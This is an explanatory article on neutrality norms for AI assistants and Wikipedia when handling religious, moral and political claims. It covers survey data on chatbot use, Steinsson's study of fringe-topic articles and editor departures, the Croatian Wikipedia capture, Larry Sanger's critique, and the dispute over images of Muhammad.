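# Neutrality disputes and AI verdicts on religious, moral and political claims

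## Neutrality norms and the claims they are asked to settle

Neutrality disputes are arguments about how a reference source should treat claims that some people hold as part of who they are and others reject. A religious, moral or political claim of this kind is a contested worldview claim. An encyclopedia, fact-checker or AI system gives a verdict when it states that such a claim is true, false, right or wrong. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued over verdicts since the site opened in 2001, and Facebook's fact-checkers later faced similar disputes. People now ask AI assistants about the same claims. These assistants are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to produce answers.

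### Fact, morality and religion in one question

People can ask an AI assistant at least three kinds of questions about abortion: factual ("Can abortion be medically necessary?"), moral ("Is abortion wrong?") and religious ("Does the soul begin at conception?").

Evidence settles the first. If a severe infection develops in the womb before the fetus can survive outside it, the woman may well die unless doctors end the pregnancy. Clinical records show what happens with and without treatment, so an assistant can answer yes and cite them. Some opponents of abortion reply that ending a pregnancy to save the woman's life is not "abortion". That objection is about the meaning of the word and doesn't change the medical finding.

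Medicine bears on the moral question too, for instance on when a fetus could feel pain. But two people can agree on every such finding and still disagree about how a fetus's life weighs against a woman's claim over her own body. No test detects a soul. Thomas Aquinas, following Aristotle, held that the rational soul arrives some weeks after conception, and many Muslim jurists put its arrival at 120 days. An assistant can report these views accurately or inaccurately, but an accurate report doesn't settle whether they are true. Many philosophers and most believers think the moral and religious questions have true answers, but a reference source has no evidence that would oblige the other side to agree.

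In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew a similar line when choosing issues for a study of AI answers. They included questions like whether to favour carbon taxes and left out questions like whether climate change is occurring.

Real questions usually mix different kinds of claims. For example, a woman might ask, "Is it a sin to end a pregnancy that could kill me?" The answer depends on how dangerous the pregnancy is, which a doctor can estimate, and on what her church teaches, which anyone can look up. It also depends on whether the church is right. If the assistant discusses survival rates in detail but doesn't mention sin, she may reasonably take the omission as a view about sin.

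### How often people ask

Politics is still a minority use of chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten US adults used them to search for information and 13% used them for news. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on a later Pew survey, gives figures for 12 to 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterms. Of the 8%, 71% had used a chatbot to check something they had heard or read about candidates or issues, and 40% had wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That is a little under 6% of all adults asking for a fact-check and about 3% asking for help choosing a candidate.

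Surveys with a broader question produce much higher figures. Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* reports that 53% of US adults in September 2025 said they never used language models to inform themselves about politics. Nearly half did so at least occasionally, and about 14% did so several times a week. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* reports that in March 2026, 47% of people aged 30 to 49 never used chatbots this way, compared with 65% of those 65 and over.

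British figures look similar. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) announces work by Sayeh Yousefi, Ben Tappin and Jens Koed Madsen, who surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults. Their article on Spill reports that fact-checking was the most common political use, at 35.8%, and that most of those users were checking things they had seen on social media. Only 4.5% of respondents had used AI to help decide how to vote. The researchers think political use may have more than doubled since July 2024, when another survey put it at 9%, though the two samples differ. In Scotland, 71% of respondents to a survey in the week before the 2026 parliamentary election said they had never used chatbots to learn about it, according to Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox*.

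ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week, according to an OpenAI analysis of its own logs reported in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Islam accounts for about 45% of them and Christianity for 34%. Some 22 million a week concern the study of religious texts, 16 million concern practices and holidays, and a similar number concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. The figures count requests rather than users, so one devout user can account for many of them. The categories also don't separate "What do Muslims believe about this?" from "Is it true?", and Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* suggests that some people may be reading about other faiths.

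OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". That is hard to put into practice. A user who asks what Jesus meant by "this is my body" will get a Catholic reading, a Baptist reading or a list of readings, and giving only the Catholic or the Baptist reading delivers a verdict even if no one intended one.

Believers have mixed views on using AI for religious purposes. According to Barna, a firm that polls American Christians, questions about faith rank well below everyday tasks among practising Christians' uses of AI. Yet roughly four in ten have used it for prayer or spiritual growth, as Insights' *New Research From Barna Finds Young Christians Turning to Chatbots* reports. Many may have tried it without doing so often. The article links part of the appeal to privacy, since people can raise doubts that would feel awkward in church, and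 reports that 40% of younger respondents rated AI's advice as trustworthy as a pastor's. However, 83% of practising Christians and 94% of pastors told Barna they worry that AI misinterprets scripture.

### Six norms

Encyclopedias, fact-checkers and AI developers mostly use six rules to handle such questions. The sample answers below all respond to "Is abortion wrong?"

| Norm | What it requires | Sample answer |
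| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstention | Declining to give a verdict | "That is a moral question, and I don't take a position on it." |
| Attribution | Reporting a claim as the view of named people or groups | "The Catholic Church teaches that abortion is gravely wrong, while the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that it is often permissible." |
| Due weight | Giving each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources | "Most academic philosophers think early abortion is permissible, and a minority argue that it is wrong." |
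| Symmetry | Treating opposed groups' equivalent questions in the same way | "Here is the best case that it is wrong, as full as the case I would give for the other side." |
| Cross-side approval | Judging an answer by whether people on opposed sides both accept it | "Opponents want to protect a life they believe has begun, supporters want to protect a woman's say over her body, and thoughtful people hold both views." |
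| Open procedure | Disclosing who judged, by what rules and with what interests, and allowing appeal | "My developer wrote the rule behind this answer; here are the rule, the company's interests and the way to appeal." |

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) rule combines attribution with due weight. Articles must represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou et al., 2025) stresses that this means describing a controversy without resolving it or settling on a middle position. It also lists stating a fact as an opinion among the forms of bias, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." Facts should be stated in the encyclopedia's own voice, without attributing them to anyone. An article following the rule would therefore state that abortion can be medically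 necessary, and would say who thinks it wrong. Many disputes on Wikipedia are about whether a given sentence should be stated as fact or attributed.

Abstention may be the safe choice for a question such as "Is abortion wrong?" Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, divide abstention into refusal, where the system does not respond to the question, and avoidance, where it gives related information but stops short of an answer. Refusal frustrates people and can keep them from things they need, such as knowledge of their own rights. Avoidance can unintentionally favour one side. If a model is asked what share of a budget should go to schools and replies that the current share is 30%, some readers will take the figure as an endorsement. Fisher and colleagues also argue that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. That seems right for a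 false medical rumour that is spreading fast, but it is less obvious for the morality of abortion, where it is hard to name the side that gains when a chatbot declines to answer.

Cross-side approval is the newest of these ideas, and the only one tested by asking the audience. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that opposing groups approve of equally and as much as possible. The definition does not require the answer to be true. They apply it only to disputes about values, and they suggest, only as a hypothesis, that having to satisfy both sides will also make answers more accurate.

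Open procedure is different because it is compatible with any verdict, or none. A label warning that an answer leans one way is a weaker version of it. Fisher and colleagues point out that the label helps readers judge the answer for themselves but does not undo any harm a slanted answer causes.

### Due weight against symmetry

These norms can conflict. Suppose one user asks an assistant for the evidence that humans evolved, and another asks for the evidence that God created them in their present form. Symmetry, taken literally, requires two answers of equal length and confidence. Due weight requires unequal answers. Biologists' publications support evolution almost without exception, so the assistant should tell the second user what creationists believe and that fossils and genetics contradict it.

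*Don't "teach the controversy"*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors, supports due weight. According to the essay, the Discovery Institute, which lobbies against evolution, uses the catchphrase "teach the controversy" to promote false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and now criticises it, rejects the term "false balance". He argues that anyone who uses it is deciding which side wins without regard to how common each view is among the public, and he calls that "the reverse of neutral".

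Wikipedia judges a view's standing by counting and weighing reliable sources, whereas Sanger appeals to what people at large believe. His standard works badly for evolution, because the right account of the fossil record would then vary from country to country. He has a better case on moral questions. The due-weight answer in the table gives the view of most academic philosophers, and an opponent of abortion could fairly ask why philosophers' views count and bishops' do not. Philosophers' majority opinion about abortion lacks the kind of backing that palaeontologists have earned by digging up fossils and testing claims against them.

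One way to soften the conflict is to define symmetry as applying the same test to both users' claims, not reaching the same result. The assistant assesses the evidence for each claim and reports what it finds. By this standard it treats both users equally, though the creationist who gets the discouraging answer may disagree.

### What changes when a chatbot answers

Everyone who looks up abortion on the English Wikipedia reads the same page. Editors argue about its wording on a public talk page, and Wikipedia keeps a record of every change. Johnson and colleagues describe good articles as the product of editors with divergent views. A single editor or source may be biased, and whatever neutrality the article has comes from combining many of them.

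The company that trains an AI assistant is in effect its only author, and increasingly writes down rules for how it should answer. The assistant answers in a private conversation, where there is no talk page and nobody with the opposite view reads the draft.

Language models also choose words partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted reply, as Fisher and colleagues note. Its answer depends on how the user phrased the question, and may depend on what information the system has about the user. To address the effect of user information, Fisher and colleagues propose a form of symmetry called uniform neutrality, written M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about users. Under this policy, a Baptist and an atheist who type the same words should get roughly the same answer. Fisher and colleagues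 also list the opposite policy, reflective neutrality, which gives each user a system that shares that user's leanings. It respects people's choices, but they rate it lower on fairness.

Either policy is hard to check from outside because the answers are private. Anyone can open two Wikipedia articles and compare them, but the Baptist and the atheist never see each other's replies. A researcher has to send matched questions, repeat them many times because replies vary by chance, and compare the results.

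### Three standards

Fisher and colleagues argue that no one can be completely neutral. A moderate view is still a position, and tolerance is a value that some people reject. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, which makes it reasonable to ask how well a norm works in practice.

The first standard is accuracy on questions that facts can settle. An assistant that declines to say whether abortion can be medically necessary fails this standard, even if it declines politely. The second is treating like cases alike. A fact-checker who demands clinical evidence from one side of the abortion debate but accepts anecdotes from the other fails this standard, even if every ruling is correct. Deciding which cases are alike is the hard part, as the creationist's complaint shows.

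The third standard is legitimacy, meaning that people accept a judge's right to judge even when it rules against them. Stray and colleagues treat this as the whole purpose of neutrality, which in their account exists to keep trust on both sides. But they measure approval of particular answers, which is slightly different, because someone can like a balanced paragraph about school vouchers without the assistant ever having told them they were wrong. Better evidence is whether people who lost appealed under the existing rules, stayed and kept arguing, or left to build a rival.

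## Homeopathy and fringe science on Wikipedia, 2001 to 2020

Homeopathy is a form of alternative medicine that treats patients with substances so diluted that often no molecule of the original remains. Reviews of clinical trials have found no reliable benefit beyond a placebo's, yet millions of people use it. The English Wikipedia has had an article on homeopathy since 2001. In the early years its editors reported what advocates and critics said. By 2015 the opening stated as fact, without attribution to critics, that "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience". Editors on both sides of that change cited Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy (NPOV).

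### How Wikipedia settles disputes

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles or undo ("revert") an edit. When two sides keep reverting each other, Wikipedians call it an edit war. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), a study of how the site's content changed, the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson describes how editors usually resolve these disputes. They restore the earlier text, and whoever wants the change has to win agreement on the article's talk page. If the few people there can't agree, they can take the question to a noticeboard, a discussion page that draws editors from across the site.

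Editors argue on a noticeboard and often vote. The standard is "consensus", which in practice usually means about two-thirds of the votes. Votes count only if the voters show that they know the rules and precedents. Without a consensus for change, the old text stays.

Editors also elect administrators, who can block accounts, and the English Wikipedia has roughly a thousand of them. A candidate generally needs about 75% support. The worst disputes go to the Arbitration Committee, whose 13 to 18 members editors elect in annual secret ballots. Turnout is small, and even the busiest election, in 2015, drew only 2,674 valid votes. Administrators and arbitrators mainly judge behaviour. They leave ordinary editors to decide whether homeopathy is a pseudoscience, but they can ban someone who keeps reverting the page.

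*Mind Your POV* (2018), a study of how articles and editors adapt to NPOV, quotes the policy as "non-negotiable" and not open to override by editor consensus. But editors still decide by consensus what neutrality requires in a particular sentence. Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger, seemed comfortable with this, saying in 2006 that "a community fills it with meaning over time".

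### Sixty-three openings

Steinsson tracked the opening sections of 63 articles from January 2001 to June 2020. He chose topics that public discussion had linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, in areas including health, climate, race, abortion, religion and politics. He picked openings because they are the most read and most disputed part of an article. For each article, he took a stable version from the end of each year, plus extra versions if the page was changing erratically, and placed each version in one of five categories.

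The homeopathy article passed through four of the categories, and Skepchick's *Study*, a sceptics' blog post about the paper, quotes the wordings. The example in the first row below is invented.

| Steinsson's category | Treatment of the fringe view | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fringe normalization | Presents it as legitimate, without criticism | "Homeopathy is a branch of medicine that helps the body heal itself." |
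| Teach the controversy | Presents it as one side of a live dispute | "controversial system of alternative medicine" (2001 to 2006) |
| False balance | Stresses the critics' evidence and expertise but gives supporters space to rebut | "lack of convincing scientific evidence supporting its efficacy" (2006) |
| Identification of the fringe view | Shows that critics are the overwhelming majority but still gives supporters some space | "the scientific community regards homeopathy as a sham" (2013) |
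| Proactive fringe-busting | States the critics' position as fact and gives supporters no space | "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" (2015) |

Steinsson uses "false balance" more narrowly than most people do. The 2001 wording is the clearer example of false balance in the ordinary sense, because a reader would have thought that doctors were divided.

None of the 63 openings moved towards normalising a fringe view. Older articles tended to start near the top of the table and move down, while newer ones tended to start near the bottom. Skepchick lists vaccine hesitancy, conversion therapy and the "Lost Cause" myth, which denies that the American Civil War was about slavery, among the articles with similar histories.

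This is good evidence that the English Wikipedia came to reject fringe views more firmly, but weaker evidence about its accuracy, which Steinsson did not measure separately. On homeopathy, vaccines and climate change, firmer rejection makes an article more accurate because the fringe claims are false. An article on abortion or a politician can become firmer without becoming more accurate. A sample of ideas with a reputation for being fringe will also probably contain few that scientists dismissed at first and later took seriously, where one would hope to see articles become more favorable.

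### How one reading of the rule won

Steinsson's explanation starts with the ambiguity of the early neutrality rule, which did not say how to treat a subject like homeopathy. Most editors took it to mean that articles should describe the controversy. They accepted weak sources as long as the article attributed the claims, and they disapproved of calling anything a pseudoscience outright.

The rule may have been less ambiguous than that. Sanger, who wrote much of it, quotes his January 2002 draft, which told editors not to make an article "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct." That seems to forbid "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" wherever there is a dispute, so editors could argue mostly about what counted as a dispute. The current policy adds that Wikipedia need not present fringe theories and mainstream scholarship as equally valid. So the rule's wording changed along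 with its interpretation, though Steinsson puts less emphasis on the change in wording.

Editors then split into two camps, which Steinsson calls anti-fringe and pro-fringe. On the homeopathy page, anti-fringe editors wanted to state the findings of strong sources as fact. Pro-fringe editors questioned the use of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, wanted the findings of sceptical studies presented as opinion, and tried to add rebuttals from homeopathy organisations.

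The anti-fringe camp won important early disputes. The Arbitration Committee ruled on climate change in 2005 and on pseudoscience in 2006, after long edit wars over whether articles should follow the scientific consensus or give weight to its opponents. The arbitrators sanctioned editors on both sides for their behaviour, but mainly prolific editors on the pro-fringe side. They also largely endorsed some of the anti-fringe camp's views.

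New guidelines helped the same camp:

- **Reliable Sources (2005)** set out a basic framework for judging sources.
- **Fringe Theory (2007)** did the same for minority and fringe views.
- **Reliable Sources (Medicine) (2008)** set a higher bar for medical claims, because editors worried that poorly sourced ones could hurt readers.

A fairly small group of experienced editors wrote the rules. Many were anti-fringe editors who were then in disputes over related articles. Steinsson says they did not write the rules to win those disputes, though the rules proved useful there. The first two rules were also broad enough to cover conspiracy theories and political extremism.

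After that, winning made further wins easier, because the editors who stayed learned the rules, became administrators and taught newcomers how to apply NPOV. Having more editors also helped, because Wikipedia generally limits each editor to three reverts of a page in 24 hours. Three allies can make nine reverts while a lone opponent can make three, so the smaller side is far more likely to break the limit.

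Departures also changed the outcome of votes. Suppose 60 editors want to ban a newspaper as a source and 40 don't. The proposal has 60% support, short of the two-thirds it needs. If 15 of the opponents leave Wikipedia, support rises to 60 out of 85, or about 71%, and the proposal passes although nobody has changed their mind.

Steinsson thinks something like this happened with the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid. Earlier discussions of such sources had ended without a ban, but in 2017 editors voted to stop using the *Mail* for statements of fact, and they banned 38 more sources over the next four years. By then many of the editors who had blocked earlier attempts were gone.

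Wikipedia's ratings of sources affect what its articles can state as fact. If *The New York Times* called something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagreed, an editor would once have attributed each view to its paper. Wikipedians now rate the *Times* as reliable and the *Post* as unreliable, so an article can call it a conspiracy theory without attribution.

### The people who left

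Some editors on the losing side kept editing against consensus until administrators banned them, and others left or edited less. A third group began using the sourcing rules they had once opposed. For instance, they insisted that when the *Times* criticised a left-wing politician, the article should state that criticism as fact too. This helped their side in individual disputes but also strengthened the rules.

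To see whether this went beyond a few prominent people, Steinsson sampled hotly contested referendums on how NPOV applies to fringe topics. He classified the voters by side and checked whether each was still active, had cut back, had left or had been banned. Pro-fringe voters disappeared at a higher rate than anti-fringe voters. He argues that the raw counts understate the loss, because many of the pro-fringe voters who left were experienced and prolific, while many of the anti-fringe voters who disappeared had never edited much.

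Steinsson's method is process tracing, which tests an explanation by how well detailed evidence from a case fits it and its rivals. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, note that researchers doing such work can become overconfident in their preferred explanation when they rely on their own sense of how strong each piece of evidence is. Steinsson sorted the editors into camps and judged what their departures meant. The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, praised the amount of evidence in the paper but pointed out that his published data omit the classifications of individual editors. Outsiders can therefore check his coding of the articles much more easily than his coding of the editors.

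He considers other explanations. One is that Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016 made editors more worried about misinformation. But the homeopathy article had reached its final category the year before, and editors had been debating the reliability of sources for nearly a decade. Another is that newcomers brought new ideas, which seems unlikely because experience counts for so much in disputes. A third is that individual editors changed their minds. Some did, but many in both camps voted the same way for years.

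Changes in the sources themselves are harder to rule out. Steinsson replies that news coverage and research did not all move in one direction across his topics. That may be true of the sample as a whole, but individual topics could still be exceptions. In March 2015, for example, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council published a large review that found no reliable evidence that homeopathy worked for any condition. Such a review would have helped the anti-fringe side even if all its opponents had stayed.

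### Conservatives and supporters of pseudoscience

Steinsson defines the pro-fringe camp as editors more supportive of "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism", and the anti-fringe camp as liberal editors who oppose conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The Signpost objected that he introduces this grouping casually and hardly justifies it. Someone who thinks the *New York Post* is a fair source on Congress may still reject homeopathy, and many people who use homeopathy are on the left.

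Steinsson illustrates the departures with three prominent editors he groups as pro-fringe. One, with about 65,000 edits, complained of "Unequal treatment of editors based on politics". Another, with 27,000, had organised Wikipedia's Conservatism project and its newsletter. The third compiled data meant to show that administrators were biased against conservatives, then abruptly retired. These complaints are the most vivid evidence of why people left, and all three are about politics rather than medicine or climate science. The best evidence that the change made articles more accurate, however, comes from science. Steinsson treats the departures and the gain in accuracy as one process. They may well overlap, but he doesn't show that someone who left over the treatment of conservatives had been wrong about anything.

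Research on political slant in Wikipedia has reached mixed conclusions. Bayer (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, reviewed a conservative think tank's report that found "mild to moderate" left-leaning bias, based on the sentiment attached to political terms in English Wikipedia articles. Bayer thought the report had ample quantitative evidence. The result would fit many conservatives having left Wikipedia, but also a bias in the news sources that editors rely on. The Signpost cites work by Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, who concluded in 2012 that articles on US politics were moving from left to right, mainly because editors had created new articles with a pro-Republican slant. They later found that most articles changed only mildly from their initial slant.

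Johnson and colleagues describe a healthier version of the same process. In the research they summarise, slanted articles attract editors with opposing views, the most biased contributors drop out, others restrain themselves, and the tone becomes more moderate. They also warn researchers not to treat having a point of view as a violation of NPOV. Politically mixed groups of editors have more constructive debates and write better articles, including on science. If so, losing one camp does some harm, though probably not much for homeopathy, where the evidence would lead most careful editors to the same conclusion. In politics or religion, where much of the disagreement is about values, the remaining editors are less likely to be corrected once their opponents have left.

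### The same rules in Croatian

The Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules as the English one but developed in the opposite direction. Steinsson uses it to show that Wikipedia's design did not guarantee the English result. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) studied how a small group of administrators took over the site and introduced far-right bias and disinformation between at least 2011 and 2020. The administrators and their allies reverted, blocked and banned editors who objected.

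The article on Jasenovac is a clear example. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp", and gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower figures of known deniers. This was false balance in the ordinary sense, and the people in charge created it to make the deniers look respectable, not because they read NPOV naively.

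In both languages, dissenters left or were banned, and the remaining editors then agreed more. This helped produce an accurate article on homeopathy in English and a dishonest article on a death camp in the other language, so agreement among the remaining editors is poor evidence that they are right. The English article on homeopathy deserves trust because readers can follow its citations to the trials.

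Kharazian and colleagues compared the Croatian edition with the Serbian one, which is similar in age and largely withstood similar threats. Based on interviews with editors, they propose three causes: the Croatian site was an attractive target, it was slow to open its administration to others, and it relied on personal ties over formal procedure. Interviews about two sites can't establish causes firmly, but the last two causes fit what happened next. Largely because of pressure from volunteers, many of the administrators had lost their powers by 2020, and the worst offenders had been banned from Wikipedia. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, published its own critical assessment.

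### Sanger's case for the original rule

Sanger wants the English Wikipedia to return to its early policy. He argues that readers of a neutral article should not be able to tell which side its writers take. He says he is not a relativist and that many claims are objectively false, but he thinks anonymous editors should not decide such matters for the whole world. In his view, readers can make up their own minds only if they see the full range of views. He also considers the present rule's reliance on "reliable sources" circular. People with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so editors who rank the sources first have already taken a side.

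His best example may be the origin of COVID-19. He writes that in the first years of the pandemic, Wikipedians either kept the idea of a laboratory leak out of articles or labelled it a conspiracy theory, although scientists were seriously discussing it by 2021. He probably overstates how far scientific opinion has moved since, because much of the published research still favours an animal origin. But if editors used that label while the question was open, they made a mistake they could have avoided by attributing the label to the people who used it.

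One of the proposal's two parts is attribution. Sanger would let an article report that astronomers commonly regard the flat-Earth theory as pseudoscience, as long as it attributes the claim to them and doesn't make it in Wikipedia's own voice. He also approves of identifying the majority and minority views. Applied to homeopathy, this would produce something close to the 2013 wording, which gave readers nearly all the information in the 2015 version. A mixture of the two, stating the trial results as fact and attributing the word "pseudoscience" to scientists, also has some merit.

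The other part is equal space for competing views, which Sanger calls the best general rule, though he allows some exceptions, for instance when many views compete. It would give homeopaths about as much room as the researchers whose trials contradict them. Readers judge the state of a debate partly by how much room each side gets, so even a carefully attributed article would suggest that the evidence was closely balanced. The early homeopathy article had this problem, and someone with a treatable illness could act on that wrong impression. Equal space would also benefit the Jasenovac deniers, though Sanger's ban on taking sides would have ruled out stating "collection and labor camp" as fact.

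Sanger eventually returned to Wikipedia to argue his case, and in June 2026 its editors banned him indefinitely. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that he had proposed a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, largely to bring in more right-leaning perspectives. While editors were debating whether to recognise it, he shared a link to the discussion with his 91,000 followers on X. Wikipedia forbids canvassing, which means recruiting outsiders to sway a decision, and an administrator said they had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier.

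Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court", with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. He has a point about procedure, since such discussions are supposed to stay open for at least 72 hours. Someone banned him sooner, and administrators had to lift the ban and reimpose it after the deadline. The case against him on canvassing still looks strong, because his own post was public. But one editor who argued for the ban also complained that he was trying to rewrite policies to suit "his political bent", which made it easier for him to tell his followers that Wikipedia had banned him for his views.

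## Religious objections on Wikipedia: images of Muhammad and the word "myth"

Many Muslims believe it is wrong to paint the Prophet Muhammad. Unlike the claim that homeopathy works, this belief can't be tested in a clinical trial. The English Wikipedia's article on Muhammad includes medieval paintings of him, and objectors have been asking editors to remove them since the mid-2000s. Some Jews and Christians object more mildly to Wikipedia calling the opening of Genesis a "creation myth".

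### The petition

In April 2007 a Pakistani programmer living in Glasgow asked editors to remove "all images showing imaginary portraits of Muhammad". People had made similar requests off and on for years, and editors generally dismissed another later in 2007. The Signpost's *Petition seeks to remove images of Muhammad* reports that he started an online petition that December. He then wrote that he might take Wikipedia to court, and an administrator blocked his account over what looked like a legal threat. Administrators quickly reconsidered, but they blocked him again, indefinitely, after he suggested that Wikipedia should discuss the view of people who consider Hitler a hero. He could therefore no longer argue his case on Wikipedia by the time newspapers noticed the petition. Michael Snow, who wrote the report, thought the programmer's behaviour "relatively mild" for an indefinite block.

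Cohen (2008) reported in *The New York Times* on 5 February that the petition had more than 80,000 signatures. Later that month, an *Observer* report in the NZ Herald gave the total as more than 180,000. Some people had probably signed twice, and some left comments disagreeing with the petition, but a counter-petition had only about 300 signatures.

The paintings came from Persian and Ottoman manuscripts of the 14th to 16th centuries. Two show Muhammad with a veil over his face, and two others, one from 1315, show his face uncovered. Some protesters asked Wikipedia to at least blur his face. Editors refused, explaining on an FAQ page that "Wikipedia is not censored for the benefit of any particular group."

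They also considered letting visitors choose whether to see the article with its images but rejected the idea, according to Middle East Forum's *Wikipedia Islam Entry Is Criticized*, which reprints Cohen's story. Objectors who wanted to hide the pictures had to adjust their own computers.

### The due-weight objection

A volunteer mediator had already tried to settle the matter. In Wikipedia's *Talk:Muhammad/Mediation Archive 3*, the mediator summarised the objectors as arguing that the images offend many Muslim readers. That argument is weak because offence is not a reason to remove relevant material under Wikipedia's rules. But some objectors had a better argument, based on Wikipedia's rule of due weight.

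ALM scientist argued in *User:ALM scientist/arbitration Muhammad* that pictures of Muhammad are an insignificant part of Muslim history. He said that artists made them during only about 300 of Islam's 1,400 years, mostly in Persia, and that even most non-Muslims have not represented Muhammad in pictures. He proposed either moving all the paintings to Wikipedia's separate article on depictions of Muhammad, or keeping fewer of them and placing them less prominently. The neutrality policy supported the second proposal fairly directly, since it listed "prominence of placement" among the ways an article can give something too much weight.

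This argument doesn't depend on accepting any religious rule, so an atheist art historian could make it. It also gives a reason to treat Muhammad's article differently from the one on Jesus, which Wikipedia illustrates with imagined portraits even though nobody knows what he looked like either. Christians have filled churches with pictures of Jesus for most of their history, whereas mosques usually display calligraphy. Editors who illustrated each man the way his followers mostly have would be applying the same test to both and getting different results.

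This argument doesn't justify removing all the images, though. By ALM scientist's own figures, artists were painting Muhammad for about a fifth of Muslim history, which seems enough for a picture or two somewhere in a long article, though not for the one at the top. Due weight is also awkward to apply here because Wikipedians wrote the rule for views, and a painting isn't a view. The natural way to extend it would be to check how scholarly biographies of Muhammad illustrate him.

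ALM scientist also accused some editors of wanting the pictures as proof that they wouldn't give in to a religious demand. If so, those editors were letting the objection decide the article's contents as much as the petitioners were.

### The case for keeping the paintings

Most defenders cited the rule against censorship, but their more persuasive argument was that Muslims disagree about the prohibition. The editors explained that it is not universal and that Shia Muslims are less strict about it. In 2008 the Persian Wikipedia was one of 37 language editions that displayed one of the disputed paintings, while the Arabic and Turkish editions used calligraphy of Muhammad's name. If English-speaking editors had obeyed the prohibition, they would have sided with some Muslims against others.

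Paul Cobb, a historian of Islam, told Cohen that Islamic teaching had traditionally discouraged such images without eliminating them, and that the idea of a total ban dates to the 20th century. He probably overstates how recent the idea is, because one of the most respected collections of Muhammad's sayings contains a warning that people who make pictures of living beings will be punished on the Day of Judgment, and jurists argued about such passages for centuries. But Muslim artists did paint Muhammad, and a reader who saw only calligraphy might conclude that they never had.

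Both arguments are good, and they conflict less than the people making them seem to have thought. The objectors are arguing about how many paintings to show and where, and the defenders about whether a religious rule can exclude them all. The article could satisfy both by putting calligraphy at the top and a couple of paintings further down, with a caption explaining how unusual such paintings are. By March 2012 it had moved some way towards this, with calligraphy of Muhammad's name in the box at the top.

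### "The beginning, not the end"

The dispute went to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which banned one editor and admonished others at the end of January 2012. It also gave administrators extra powers to sanction disruptive editors on any page about Muhammad.

The most useful part of the decision was a principle the arbitrator Newyorkbrad proposed. He wrote that when editors disagree about controversial material, citing the rule against censorship is often only "the beginning, not the end" of working out what an article should include. Under the principle, editors should then seek consensus using their knowledge of the subject and any relevant policies. Lord Roem (2012), in *Five open cases, voting on proposed decisions in two cases*, counted eleven arbitrators in favour.

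A case unrelated to Islam shows the reasoning more clearly. Religion News Service describes a Wikipedia user who added photographs of Mormons' sacred undergarments, which the church prefers not to discuss, to as many articles as he could, including "Clothing" and "Church etiquette". "Wikipedia is not censored" is a fair answer to a Mormon who complains that the photographs are offensive, but it doesn't justify having them in an article on church etiquette. Editors still have to ask whether a picture is relevant, what a reader would learn from it, and whether a less offensive picture would teach the same thing. A photograph of the garments might meet these tests in an article about the garments but not in "Clothing" or "Church etiquette".

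The principle required defenders of the Muhammad images to say what each painting added, but it didn't require them to remove the paintings. The arbitrators didn't say how much weight editors should give to offence in that analysis, which was probably the question editors most needed help with.

The Signpost reported that the arbitrators voted 6 to 4 to ask the community to hold a discussion and reach a "definite consensus". They also encouraged the existing disputants to consider whether taking part would be useful, because, according to the summary in Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Index/Cases/2012*, exasperation can make people "unprofessional or unreceptive to compromise". That advice is sensible for calming an argument, but it risks losing the people who know the subject best, and the objectors may have had few of them.

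### The 2012 vote

The discussion opened on 20 March 2012 with ten questions and a short history of the dispute, including the differences between Sunni and Shia views. Editors had until 19 April to take part, and then three administrators who had stayed out of the dispute would assess the result. Eissfeldt and Bayer (2012), in *Controversial content saga continues, while the Foundation tries to engage editors*, add that German Wikipedians picked up the story within hours and pointed out that Islam is not the only religion that objects to sacred images.

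The idea of reader choice came back in a new form, illustrated by Wikipedia's *Functional hatnote demo*. A message at the top of the article would have let readers hide all the images, including maps and calligraphy, with one click and restore them with another. The software would not have saved the choice, so the images would have been visible again on the next visit.

Hiding all the pictures meant that nobody at Wikipedia had to decide which were objectionable. The message would barely have inconvenienced other readers. But it would not have satisfied anyone who objects to publishing the paintings at all, and the petition had asked for the paintings to be removed. Some editors were also wary of tools for hiding images in general. German Wikipedians had protested months earlier against a proposed filter for sexual and violent images.

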